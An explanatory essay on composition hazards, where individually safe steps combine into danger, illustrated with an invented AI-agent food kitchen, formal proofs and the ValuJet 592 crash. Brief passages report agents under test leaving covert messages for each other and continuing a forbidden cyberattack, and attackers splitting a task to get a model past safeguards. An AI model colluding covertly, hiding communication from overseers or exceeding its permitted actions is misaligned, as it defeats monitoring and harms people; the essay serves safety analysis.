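# Hazards that arise only when individually safe agent steps are combined

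## What is a hazard that no single step contains?

A composition hazard is a danger that arises only from combining several steps, each of which meets its own safety requirement. Safety engineers have long studied such hazards in aircraft, spacecraft and transport. These hazards now matter for AI safety too, because companies have begun to hand chains of work to AI systems that each see only their own part.

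A hazard that no single step contains can arise in a hypothetical business that sells chilled curries and uses four AI agents in its kitchen. The usual spice blend is out of stock, so the sourcing agent buys a substitute from the company's list of approved products. Unlike the old blend, the substitute contains mustard, which the supplier correctly declares on the data sheet. The storage agent files the delivery under the old blend's product code, because it is instructed to give a substitute the code of the product it replaces. The preparation agent selects ingredients by product code, so it uses the substitute in the curry. The labelling agent prints the ingredients from the recipe record, which was written for the old blend and doesn't list mustard. A customer with a mustard allergy reads the label, buys the curry and has a severe reaction.

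The harm at the end of this chain is common. *Microbiological Hazards, Not Undeclared Allergens, Dominate United States Food Recalls* covers 24,761 product recall records from 2013 to 2025, of which 6,717, a little over a quarter, concern undeclared allergens. That count doesn't show the causes, but many cases must come from plain mistakes. *The Risk of Undeclared Allergens on Food Labels for Pediatric Patients* lists cross-contamination and manufacturers' labelling errors among the causes of accidental reactions. In the invented kitchen, the harm occurred even though nobody made a plain mistake.

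### The terms, worked through in the kitchen

An agent is whoever carries out a step and makes choices in it, whether a person, a firm or an AI system. A human warehouse clerk following the same filing rule would have done exactly what the storage agent did. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it plans, acts, observes the result and continues. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared the report for the country's industry department.

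The four steps form a pipeline, a sequence in which each agent works on what the previous one handed over. A handoff is the point where goods, data or instructions, along with any accompanying record, pass from one agent to the next. In the kitchen, the important handoff is the one out of storage. The spice leaves with a product code, but the data sheet that mentions mustard stays in the purchasing file.

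A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. The usual engineering definition comes from STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards that Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in *STPA Handbook*. The handbook's definition, reproduced in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), says that a hazard leads to a loss "together with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". The allergic customer is the worst-case condition here. The hazard exists as soon as the curry and its label leave the line, even if everyone who buys that batch tolerates mustard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near-miss as an unplanned event that causes no loss but could have done so under other conditions.

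A local check is a safety check that sees one step, message or component at a time. The kitchen has four, which check whether the blend is on the approved list, whether the delivery carries a valid code, whether the cook used the codes in the recipe, and whether the label matches the recipe record. All four pass. But no one checks whether the label lists what is in the pot, which would have protected the customer. Reid and colleagues call this a task verification gap, meaning that each agent's work is checked but no one checks the finished product against what the user wanted.

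The kitchen has a composition hazard because every step meets its own requirement while the system violates a requirement that belongs to no step. The parts are also harmless separately. If the mustard blend had come under a new code, the preparation agent would have found no match for the recipe and stopped. The label would have been true if the old code had still referred to the old blend.

The closest published match to this definition comes from laboratory automation. In *LAP*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol for AI agents to operate scientific instruments, and they divide safety by who can enforce it. Each instrument's own software enforces its physical limits, and the protocol handles human permission for dangerous or irreversible actions. The remaining hazards are those that no single instrument's agent can detect, and their leading example is "a sequence of individually-safe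 steps that is unsafe in combination". They assign these hazards mainly to whatever coordinates the laboratory. The protocol was only a design at publication, so it supports the concept but gives no evidence of how often such sequences occur.

Software engineers call much the same thing a "compositional safety failure". *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) uses the term for individually validated components that interact to produce unsafe behaviour, and traces the idea to research on software features that work on their own but conflict when combined. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a formal version, in which two agents that cannot individually reach a forbidden outcome can sometimes reach it jointly.

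This kind of hazard can arise without AI and with only a few steps. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company on the coast of Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When drivers took the cars onto local ferries and switched off their engines, the ferries' movement caused the devices to disable the cars. The devices and the ferries had all worked as designed, but the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

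The kitchen's storage rule looks bad now, but that doesn't show that the storage step contained the hazard, because a reviewer could fault any of the four steps in the same way. The sourcing agent could have rejected substitutes with new allergens, the preparation agent could have read the packaging, and the labelling agent could have worked from the data sheet. Any one of these would have prevented the accident. Yet each rule had a decent reason behind it beforehand. Keeping the old code, for example, makes stock easy to find and does no harm when the substitute has the same ingredients, and an inspector looking at storage alone would not have had the recipe to hand. A workable test is whether a competent inspector, with only the requirements and information of that step, would have failed it. If so, the case is an ordinary fault. The test is a little imprecise, since the result depends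 on how much one thinks each agent ought to have known.

### Error spread, collusion and deliberate division

People often group several other failures in chains of agents under "multi-agent risk". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) separates collusion, cascading failures and emergent harmful behaviour, which need different remedies.

This kind of hazard is most often confused with an error that spreads, in which one step goes wrong and the next agent accepts the bad output as good. In a real case from September 2024, British authorities warned people with peanut allergies to avoid mustard. FGS Ingredients, a Leicester importer, had withdrawn all its mustard because peanut might have contaminated it. The Food Standards Agency's *Mustard ingredients and peanut contamination* records that the firm's direct customers then withdrew products, followed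 by customers further down the chain. BBC News' *Firm investigating potential peanut contamination* counted 70 recalled food products, and Food Standards Scotland reported that investigators had traced the mustard to three suppliers in India.

The suspected defect was in one ingredient, although the chain was long and its effects were wide. A good enough test of the mustard on arrival could have caught it. Testing the spice in the invented kitchen would not help, because the substitute blend matches its data sheet exactly. Better local checks are the natural remedy for a spreading error, but they can leave a composition hazard in place.

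Collusion means that agents coordinate on something their rules forbid, whether openly, through hidden signals, or merely by watching one another. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36% after adoption, though the algorithms, which were not language models, had no way to communicate. Such silent collusion comes close to a composition hazard, since no single price looks wrong. It differs from the kitchen example because each algorithm adjusts to its rivals and its owner profits from the result, whereas the kitchen's agents do not adapt to one another and nobody gains from the missing word on the label.

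Outside observers will find it harder to distinguish this hazard from deliberate division, in which a person splits a harmful task into parts that look innocent and gives them to different agents, none of which would have accepted the whole. Anderson (2026) recalls an example in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had used the company's model Claude in this way to get past safeguards during an espionage campaign. As in the kitchen, each part can pass its local check, so a monitor that looks at one part at a time can miss the harm in both cases. But deliberate division involves someone with a plan, whom investigators can look for and courts can punish. In the curry case there is no plan to find, only four sets of instructions that several people probably wrote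 at different times.

Real cases often combine several categories. Walker and Gowland (2015), in *Deadly fraud*, looked at British court cases over allergens in food, including the discovery of peanuts in place of more expensive almonds. They found causes ranging from accident and corner-cutting to intentional, even criminal, substitution. A single case could involve a trader who knowingly sells peanut powder as almond powder, a wholesaler who passes it on in good faith, and a restaurant that keeps careful allergen records but serves it to a regular customer whose allergy the staff know well.

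The AI incidents that Anderson reviews also don't fit neatly into one category. In one, agents under test at OpenAI left messages for each other through a channel not intended for that purpose, and some justified continuing a forbidden cyberattack by saying that their peers were already doing it. This involved both collusion and the spread of bad behaviour from agent to agent. Individual agents were also at fault, because Anderson thinks they were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for those tests, so the episode is poor evidence about what monitors would have missed.

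### How much of the chain one organisation can see

The definition doesn't specify who owns the agents, but ownership matters a great deal for preventing hazards like the mislabelled curry. Reid and colleagues sort systems of AI agents into three governance tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as in the kitchen described so far. The company writes all four sets of instructions, grants the permissions, owns the logs and can change the filing rule immediately. It can also run the four agents together in a test kitchen before they cook for anyone. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of test because individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives deployers the same advice. But the company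 may not look for the hazard. The facts about the spice are spread across the working contexts of several agents, and no single record holds them all unless the company builds one.

Now suppose the business rents its storage from a warehouse firm and leaves the labels to a printing firm, all under an agreed set of rules, an arrangement called federated governance. Each firm can see and change only its own agents. It cannot inspect how the others have designed or configured theirs, and its logs stop at the company boundary. Two firms can also use the same data field to mean different things. For the warehouse, a product code might mean "goes wherever this item went", while for the printer it means "contains these ingredients". Either reading is sensible, but together they leave the mustard off the label. To change anything beyond its own agents, a firm has to go through the agreement or the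 shared infrastructure, using common definitions, enforced message formats or joint tests. It also cannot recall, on its own authority, anything that has already passed to another firm.

Open environments have no common authority. The sourcing agent might buy from a seller it found on the internet, whose agent no one vouches for. The business may be unable to tell who is responsible for that agent, or even whether it is dealing with an AI. It is left mostly with measures it can take alone, which are to restrict what its agent may buy, treat every incoming claim about ingredients as unverified, or refuse to deal. It can also join voluntary standards for identity and reputation, though Reid and colleagues judge the infrastructure for them largely immature.

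A company can easily misjudge its own tier. If a supplier starts using an AI agent to answer orders, a system that the kitchen's owner believed was entirely in-house now includes an agent the owner does not control. The boundary between organisations can also fall within one firm, because Reid and colleagues count a division or team as an organisation when it governs its own agents. In the industry consultations for their report, which reflect mid-2026, agents that companies had deliberately connected to one another were rare outside programming. Tightly restricted systems that did pass work between agents often ran only one agent at a time, and typically sent the full original context with the work, as if the kitchen had sent the data sheet along with the spice.

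## Why can safe steps add up to an unsafe whole?

In the curry kitchen, every agent met its own requirement and the result was still dangerous. This is partly because some outcomes need several conditions at once, and a check on one agent may cover only one of them. Cosimo Spera turned this observation into a formal proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (March 2026). Engineers and social scientists who study accidents had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier, though they disagree about what exactly goes wrong.

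### Spera's proof, step by step

Spera describes a system by its capabilities, the things it can do, such as searching for flights or looking up a customer. A capability can come from an AI model, an ordinary program or a person. Each one is a point in a diagram, and rules connect the points. A rule has preconditions and results, and it fires only when all its preconditions are present. In Spera's running example, a travel assistant can book a flight once it has both an optimised price and a visa check. Spera represents such rules with a directed hypergraph, in which a single arrow can start from several points together. In an ordinary diagram, each arrow runs from one point to one other point, so it can't show that both are required.

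The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is A plus everything that the rules can eventually produce from it. It can be computed by firing every rule whose preconditions are all present, adding the results to the set, and repeating until a round adds nothing new. The travel assistant starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and retrieving the customer's profile. After five rounds it has all twelve in the example, including offering a discounted package. Spera marks some capabilities as forbidden and defines a set as safe if its closure contains none of them.

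Two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and three points are enough to prove it. Suppose the points are u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. An agent with only u₁ can't use the rule, so its closure (everything it can reach) is {u₁}, which is safe. An agent with only u₂ is safe for the same reason. Together, the two agents can use the rule, so their closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe. This could not happen if every rule had only one precondition, because one of the agents could then reach alone anything the pair could reach.

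The curry needs a slightly bigger diagram. Each of the four agents contributes one fact, and three rules do the rest. (Treating facts as capabilities stretches Spera's term a little, but the logic is the same.)

| Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|
| The substitute contains mustard; it carries the old blend's code; the kitchen picks ingredients by code | Mustard is in the curry |
| The label copies the old recipe record | The label omits mustard |
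| Mustard is in the curry; the label omits mustard | The curry contains undeclared mustard (forbidden) |

With all four facts present, the first round puts mustard in the curry and leaves it off the label, and the second round reaches the forbidden point. If any one fact is missing, the closure does not reach that point. So each agent is safe alone, and so are all six pairs and all four groups of three. A company that tested its agents two or three at a time would find nothing wrong.

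Hazards that need more than two parts also occur in experiments. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* documents 18 cases in which three updates to different parts of an AI agent, such as its memory and its tools, were unsafe together. Each update was safe by itself, and so was every pair.

### How much the proof establishes

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians have long worked with Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Computer scientists use Petri nets, diagrams in which a step can occur only when all its inputs are available. Both show the same effect. Security researchers have also studied for decades how someone can combine several permissions into a more dangerous one. Spera applies this to AI agents and adds methods for computing what a group of them can reach.

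A bigger limit is that the proof starts from a complete list of rules and forbidden points. Given that list, a computer finds the curry hazard instantly. But nobody in the kitchen had written down that a new spice, an old code and an old recipe record together result in undeclared mustard, and a company that had written it down would probably have changed the filing rule. The calculation can catch a combination that people never put together, but only if they have already described each of its pieces.

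Safeguards are also awkward to represent in the model. Adding a capability can only enlarge the closure, so a fifth agent who compares the data sheet with the label could never make the modeled kitchen safer. Representing this inspector would require deleting a rule.

Spera's claim that better component design cannot repair the failure is too strong. If the sourcing agent refused every substitute with a new allergen, the system could not reach the forbidden point, whatever the other three agents did. The theorem does show that checking each agent by itself against the final outcome is not enough. Stricter local rules can work, but someone has to choose them with the whole chain in mind. Here, they would also block many substitutes that the kitchen would have labelled correctly.

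Two of the paper's other theorems are wrong, although the main result doesn't depend on either. One is that capabilities bring diminishing returns, from which Spera derives a guarantee that picking them greedily, one at a time, comes close to the best choice. The three-point example contradicts diminishing returns, because u₁ and u₂ each add one point alone but add three together.

The other mistake is Spera's argument that recognising a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean the problem probably has no fast general solution. A minimal unsafe set is unsafe but becomes safe if any member is removed. An easy, fast method for recognising one is to compute the closure of the set, then compute it again with each member removed in turn. For the kitchen, this takes five short calculations. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be slow, however, because their number can grow exponentially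 with the size of the system.

Spera also examined 900 trajectories, or step-by-step records of AI systems using several tools, from two public benchmarks, and found a joint dependency in 42.6% of them (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). A joint dependency means only that some step needed at least two things at once, as the flight booking needs a price and a visa check. Much ordinary, useful work includes such steps. The figure is decent evidence that diagrams whose arrows each allow only one precondition misdescribe a lot of what agents do. It doesn't show how often agents reach a dangerous combination, and Spera doesn't present any of the records as a safety incident. The count is also preliminary, because in one benchmark a program inferred the dependencies and people checked a tenth of the records, and replications on two further benchmarks were still pending. Spera has a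 commercial stake, since a provisional patent covers the methods.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, describe the theorem as an existence proof that doesn't predict how common the problem is. To measure that, they studied one public registry of skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for AI assistants. Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed an individual safety scan, which gives 211,575 possible pairs. An automated scanner flagged 22.25% of these pairs because their combined abilities matched at least one of ten forbidden patterns. People then audited a sample of 200 matches, and after weighting for how common each pattern was, only about 18% of matches were real risks. With one further assumption, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all the pairs were risky. That is a better guide to frequency than 42.6%, but it counts combinations that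 an assistant could misuse. Whether an assistant did misuse them in tests depended heavily on the AI model. Wang and colleagues, too, had to write down the forbidden patterns in advance.

### Which properties survive composition

If stricter local rules can work, it matters which rules are strict enough. Since at least the 1980s, computer scientists have studied the general question of whether a system has a property when all its parts have it.

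The easiest case is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose the kitchen required every container's record to list all the allergens inside. The sourcing agent meets this condition because the data sheet arrives with the spice. The storage agent breaks it by filing the mustard blend under a code whose record doesn't list mustard, so the storage step would fail a check on its own. If all four agents preserve the condition, it holds after the last step, and it would still hold if the company added ten more agents that preserve it.

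An invariant gives this protection only if each agent preserves it from every permitted starting point, including those that other agents create. "No curry with undeclared mustard has left the line" does not meet this requirement. The labelling agent preserves it while the curry contains no mustard, but the same action breaks it once someone has added mustard. Spera's three-point example has the same problem, because each agent avoids f only while the other is absent. The allergen record works better as an invariant because it constrains what each agent hands to the next.

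An observer can judge a condition like this from a single run of the system. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such conditions trace properties, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run. Trace properties that forbid some bad event are safety properties in the technical sense, and invariants are the standard way to prove them. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, notes that general theories already exist for composing properties of this kind.

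Other requirements concern several runs at once. Non-interference, a standard requirement in computer security, requires that the actions of users with access to secrets not affect what users without access can see. Checking it means comparing one run with another in which the secret actions didn't happen. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties. In one of their examples, a system splits a secret into several shares and can output a share when it runs. A run that outputs one share doesn't reveal the secret, but anyone who collects all the shares over many runs can reconstruct it. For a fixed number of shares, an engineer can check the system by treating that many copies of it as one large system and looking for a violation in a single run of that larger system.

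Secrecy requirements can fail when secure parts are connected. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) took up this problem. A later report that McCullough co-wrote, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), gives the example of two systems, A and B, that exchange secret messages. At some point each stops counting and publicly prints "odd" or "even", according to how many secret messages it has sent and received. Either system is secure alone because it can also send secret messages unprompted, so an outsider who sees "odd" can't tell whether anyone put a secret message in.

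A and B can be connected so that each one's secret outputs go to the other and a shared signal stops both counts. Every message between them then adds one to both totals. If nobody outside sends a secret message, the totals are equal, so both systems print the same word. When one prints "odd" and the other "even", the outsider knows that at least one secret message came in from outside, which neither word would have revealed by itself.

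Brackin and colleagues offer a stronger requirement called restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input may not change anything inside a system that could affect its later public behaviour. System B fails because a secret message just before the stop signal can change the word it prints. They prove that connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. Restrictiveness is the formal counterpart of a stricter rule for the sourcing agent. Each part has to meet a higher standard than its own safety requires, but the engineer needn't re-examine the whole after every new connection.

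How the parts are connected also matters. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) shows that several secrecy properties survive when one system feeds the next, but fewer survive when outputs loop back, as they do between A and B. Composition can also help, since Mantel proves that a whole can acquire secrecy properties that nobody has proved for its parts. In the simplest case, the parts that handle secrets have no physical connection to the parts that the public sees.

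Undeclared mustard belongs to the easier class because one batch and its label are enough to show the violation. In principle, local checks could protect the kitchen by enforcing a well-chosen invariant, but someone has to think of that invariant before an accident happens.

### Three accounts of accidents

Accident researchers have long disagreed about how far people can foresee such combinations. The sociologist Charles Perrow was pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that complex systems always contain small faults, which can interact in ways that operators don't understand at the time. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one event sets off the next with little slack, the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these accidents normal because such systems make them very likely over years or decades. His main example was the 1979 accident at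 the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which he refused to blame on inept operators or managers, or on poor regulation.

The psychologist James Reason gave more weight to defences. In his account from around 1990, an organisation protects itself with several layers, each with holes in it, like slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, the unsafe acts that directly lead to the accident. Others are latent failures, which may have no effect for months. For example, storing two drugs in similar packaging on neighbouring pharmacy shelves is a latent failure until someone picks up the wrong one. The practical advice is fairly hopeful, since organisations can find and close the holes and add layers where the existing ones are thin.

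The engineer Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, argues that safety is a property of the whole system and depends on whether its controls keep the combined behaviour of its parts within safe limits. On this view, a system can be dangerous even when every part is reliable and nothing has failed. The rental cars on the Washington ferries are a good example, because engineers could have tested each anti-theft device for years without finding a defect.

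Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply Leveson's approach to AI agents that write code inside the companies that develop them. They decided against fault trees, a common technique that traces a bad outcome back to the failures of individual parts, because it misses dangers that come from how the parts interact. In public documents, they found descriptions of who or what reviews each code change, but no mention of anyone responsible for monitoring the combined effect of the changes. They note that some of the roles missing from these documents may exist inside the companies.

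The three accounts differ most clearly over whether an accident needs a failure. Perrow's definition requires at least two failures, Reason's model requires a hole in every layer, and Leveson's requires no failure at all. The curry case fits Leveson's account best. A follower of Reason could reply that the filing rule was itself a latent failure, like the similar drug packaging, which isn't defective either. To that extent the dispute is about words, but the choice of words affects what an investigator does next. Someone looking for the failed part will probably stop at the storage rule, and may never notice that the labelling agent would leave out any ingredient that changes without a change to the recipe record.

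The value of adding more checks is also disputed. If four independent checks each miss one error in ten, only one error in 10,000 gets past all of them. If the four share a blind spot, they may all miss the same one in ten, and a fifth check with that blind spot won't help. A second comparison of the curry label with the recipe record would also have passed. Perrow also worried that safety devices add complexity and so create new interactions. Reason's picture is still useful, as long as nobody assumes that the holes fall randomly and independently in each slice.

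Perrow's theory is less useful for predicting where composition hazards will arise. The kitchen is not very complex, because its four steps run in a line, and it is not tightly coupled, because a batch could wait in the cold store for a day while someone checked it. The hazard still arises, and a company that looked for such hazards only in its most complicated systems would miss it.

### How the gap opens in practice

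The same few mechanisms recur in these cases, and the kitchen example has all of them. One is an unstated assumption. The storage rule depended on substitutes having the same ingredients, which may have been true for years before the mustard arrived. The rental company's device made sense if only a thief would move a car with its engine off. Each assumption was reasonable in its original setting, but nobody wrote it down for the people who would later depend on it. In formal methods, a part's specification explicitly includes the assumptions made about its inputs. McLean describes one such framework, and component contracts use the same idea.

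Information can also disappear at a handoff, as the mention of mustard did when a product code replaced the data sheet. Nobody can pass on everything, so whoever designs the shorter record has to guess what later agents will need. AI agents may also change the form of the content, not just its length. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that defences may fail after information is transformed downstream. For instance, a filter that looks for a particular allergen warning might miss it once another agent has paraphrased the document.

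Sometimes every record is accurate, but a change in context makes it unsafe. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* illustrates this with an AI agent whose authorised users may access any bank account it has stored. One update adds Bob to the authorised users, and a separate update stores a bank account in the agent's memory. Either update is safe by itself because it leaves Bob without access to any account, but together they let him access the stored one.

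To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers ran an AI agent in four versions: without updates, with each of two updates alone, and with both. They used no attacker and kept only the pairs of updates for which the first three versions were safe and still did their work. The version with both updates was unsafe in 43 pairs. The rate ranged from 1.5% of 1,243 pairs on one benchmark to 18% of only 11 on another, so quoting a typical figure would be unwise. The experiment shows that a correct safety approval can go out of date even if the approved component has not changed.

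The remaining mechanism is a test that measures a proxy, which is easier to check than what matters and normally matches it. The kitchen compares the label with the recipe record because the record normally matches the pot. Written procedures are another common proxy, in this case for how work is done. Leveson points out that workers almost never follow them exactly, often for sensible reasons such as time pressure, so auditors who check the manual can approve a process that nobody uses.

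Tests of AI agents have a similar weakness. Even a test of the complete agent covers only the interactions its runs trigger. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* finds that many benchmarks still test one boundary at a time, while real failures cross several. Checking the real thing instead of a proxy is often possible but expensive. The kitchen could send every batch to a laboratory and compare the result with the label, but it would have to justify the expense before the mismatch had occurred.

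## How did ValuJet flight 592 come to carry live oxygen generators marked as empty?

The curry kitchen is invented, but a similar loss of information between steps preceded a real disaster. On 11 May 1996, a plane operated by the American low-cost airline ValuJet caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed into the Everglades about ten minutes after take-off, killing all 110 people aboard. Its forward cargo hold contained five cardboard boxes of old oxygen generators, which the shipping ticket described as empty. The fullest account is *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain, ValuJet Airlines Flight 592* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

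An oxygen generator is a steel cylinder, up to about 25 centimetres long, that supplies oxygen to the masks above passengers' seats. Pulling a mask removes a pin, which lets a spring-loaded hammer strike a small explosive cap. The explosion starts a chemical reaction that releases oxygen and typically heats the outside of the cylinder to 230–260 °C. A plastic safety cap can block the hammer while the generator is out of its bracket.

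Much of the later trouble came from confusion between the words "expended" and "expired." A generator is expended once it has fired, and expired once it passes its 12-year service life, whether or not it has fired. The manufacturer set that limit because of concerns about how long the core would hold together, not because the chemicals weaken, so an expired generator can be as dangerous as a new one.

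### From the hangar to the hold

Early in 1996, ValuJet bought three used MD-80 aircraft and sent them to SabreTech, a maintenance contractor in Miami. Most of the oxygen generators on two of them had expired, so ValuJet ordered SabreTech to replace all the generators on both. Workers removed about 144. Mechanics reported that about six had fired, and investigators found no record that anyone had fired the rest. Most of the old generators ended up in the five boxes.

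ValuJet supplied a seven-step work card for removing the generators. The card warned about the heat, and its second step was to put a safety cap on any generator that had not been expended. The aircraft manufacturer's manual had an eighth step, on storage and disposal, which the card left out. Under the manual, generators should be fired before disposal. Alaska Airlines' card for the same job required mechanics to fire every generator they removed and treat it as hazardous waste. A mechanic who followed ValuJet's card exactly would have finished with a capped but live generator and no instructions for what to do with it.

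SabreTech had no safety caps. Its Miami staff had never done this job before, and the contract appears to have made ValuJet responsible for supplying such unusual items. The mechanics considered using the caps from the new generators, but those had to stay on until a final test of the masks. Instead, they taped down or cut off the cords that pull the pins. At least some of them knew the canisters became very hot, because they had seen several go off. One mechanic said he had overheard a colleague asking a supervisor for caps, but the supervisor denied that anyone had raised the matter.

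In all, 72 people logged about 910 hours on the replacement, but one mechanic signed the work card for each aircraft. The signed cards recorded that the caps had been fitted, though none had. One of the two mechanics had removed 30 to 35 generators and the other only about ten. Both said that when they signed, they were thinking about whether the aircraft in the hangar was fit to fly, which it was, because the new generators were in place. An inspector who signed a final form knew that the caps were missing, but said a lead mechanic had assured him that the stores department would deal with it. SabreTech owed ValuJet $2,500 for each day an aircraft was late, and its staff were working 12-hour shifts, seven days a week.

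One of ValuJet's representatives at SabreTech had also noticed the uncapped generators. He said he warned the mechanics that they were hazardous and repeatedly asked for a box of them to be moved. The box was moved after about three weeks, and he never learned where it had gone. SabreTech's inspector, supervisor and project manager all denied that he had spoken to them about it.

The mechanics knew that the old generators could still fire, but the tags they attached did not show this. Most of the generators got green tags, meaning "repairable", although SabreTech's manual required red tags for condemned parts. As the reason for removal, the mechanics wrote phrases such as "expired" or "out of date", which were true but did not show whether a generator had fired. A mechanic then carried three of the five boxes to the area where SabreTech kept ValuJet's property. He told nobody there what was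 inside, and no written procedure required him to. Investigators could not establish who brought the other two.

A few days before the crash, SabreTech's director of logistics ordered staff to clear the floor of the shipping area because a potential customer was coming to inspect it. He expected ValuJet to send someone to decide what to do with its parts. ValuJet put off arranging that visit until Monday 13 May, two days after the crash. Meanwhile, a stock clerk asked the director whether he could pack the boxes for shipment to ValuJet's base in Atlanta. The clerk remembered him agreeing, but the director said he had never given permission.

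The stock clerk repacked the canisters on their sides, added bubble wrap and labelled the boxes "aircraft parts". He thought a green tag meant "unserviceable" and therefore assumed the canisters were empty. He had not read the reason for removal, though the word "expired" might not have corrected him. He then asked a receiving clerk to write "Oxygen Canisters - Empty" on the shipping ticket. The receiving clerk, who saw only sealed boxes, shortened "Oxygen" to "Oxy" and put quotation marks around "Empty". Langewiesche (1998), in *The lessons of ValuJet 592*, reports that the quotation marks were a habit rather than a sign of doubt. The same clerk had also put them around "5 boxes". The stock clerk's guess was now written on the ticket as a description of the cargo, without the word "generator".

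On 11 May, a SabreTech driver took the boxes and three tyres to the aircraft. ValuJet's lead ramp agent showed the ticket to the first officer, who agreed to the load. According to the agent, they did not discuss the word "Empty". Another agent stacked the boxes on top of a large tyre, with nothing to hold them in place. He heard a clink from one box and felt objects moving inside.

The hold had no smoke detector or extinguisher, and the regulations did not require either. It was designed with a fire-resistant lining and a limited air supply, so that a fire would use up the oxygen and die down. This could not work when the generators were supplying the fire with oxygen. At least one generator activated between loading and the take-off run. About six minutes into the flight, a tyre in the hold probably burst, and the pilots at first thought they had an electrical fault. Less than four minutes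 later, the aircraft crashed into the swamp.

### Which steps were safe on their own?

ValuJet is a mixed case, because several people broke written rules while others did roughly what their jobs required.

| Step | Written rule | How it looked to the person doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving off the caps | Broken | Taping or cutting the cords seemed to prevent accidental firing |
| Signing the work cards | Broken | The aircraft under repair was fit to fly |
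| Using green tags | Broken | A routine way to label removed parts |
| Leaving the boxes in ValuJet's area | No rule required a warning | The parts belonged to ValuJet |
| Packing and sending the boxes | Broken | The clerk believed he had permission and that the canisters were empty |
| Writing the ticket | The description was false | The receiving clerk copied what he had been given |
| Accepting the boxes | Disputed | The ticket listed empty canisters and tyres |
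| Using a hold without a detector | Followed | Standard equipment for this aircraft |

A competent inspector looking only at the removal job would have failed it for the missing caps, so their absence was an ordinary fault. The NTSB concluded that the accident very likely would not have happened if the caps had been on.

Caps probably would not have kept the generators off the aircraft, though. In April 1997, almost a year after the crash, a maintenance contractor shipped seven capped generators on a Continental Airlines passenger flight in a consignment described only as "aircraft parts". Staff found them in a warehouse ten days later. At SabreTech, an ordinary fault left the generators able to fire, and after a series of handoffs the paperwork described them as empty canisters.

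The handoffs are much closer to the curry case. Leaving a customer's parts in the customer's area is sensible, and so is copying a colleague's description. According to the NTSB, the wrong tags probably made no difference, because the stock clerk would have returned red-tagged parts to the customer too. The signatures were supposed to protect the MD-80s in the hangar, and nobody at SabreTech was clearly responsible for what the old parts might do to another plane.

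Accounts differ most over whether the ramp agents and the first officer should have accepted the boxes. The NTSB judged their acceptance "not unreasonable", given the ticket's wording. Langewiesche is harsher, pointing out that fired generators contain a toxic residue, so ValuJet, which was not allowed to carry hazardous materials, could not lawfully have taken them even if they had been empty. Both the lead ramp agent and the first officer had training in recognising such cargo. Langewiesche seems right about the rule, but the ticket listed canisters, not generators, and an empty hospital oxygen tank would have been harmless. Still, ValuJet's manual warned that general descriptions could conceal hazards, so an agent who followed it closely would have asked a question.

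### A system accident?

The NTSB named three probable causes. SabreTech failed to prepare, package and identify the live generators properly. ValuJet failed to oversee its maintenance contractor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in holds of this type. The NTSB also cited the FAA's weak supervision as a contributing factor. The FAA's inspector for SabreTech, for instance, was responsible for 30 other certificate holders.

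Langewiesche, a pilot and journalist, accepted most of these facts but drew a gloomier conclusion. He called the crash a nearly perfect "system accident", the kind that Perrow called normal. Much of his argument concerns the work card, which required mechanics under pressure to distinguish expired canisters from expended ones, and then to put caps they didn't have on those that were not expended. In his view, the two who signed were the slowest to slip away when supervisors wanted signatures, and almost any of their colleagues would have done the same. He also shared Perrow's worry about added safety measures, pointing out that the generators were themselves safety devices and that workers had removed them because of a rule about the generators' age.

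This explains well how ordinary people came to make these mistakes, but it is less convincing as an argument that nobody could have prevented the crash. The FAA already knew of five fires that generators had started between 1986 and 1994, the first of which destroyed an unoccupied airliner in Chicago. The 1994 fire, at a freight company in Los Angeles, began in a box of 37 generators packed in almost the same way as ValuJet's, with taped cords, bubble wrap and no safety caps. Alaska Airlines' card also shows that clear instructions for the job were possible.

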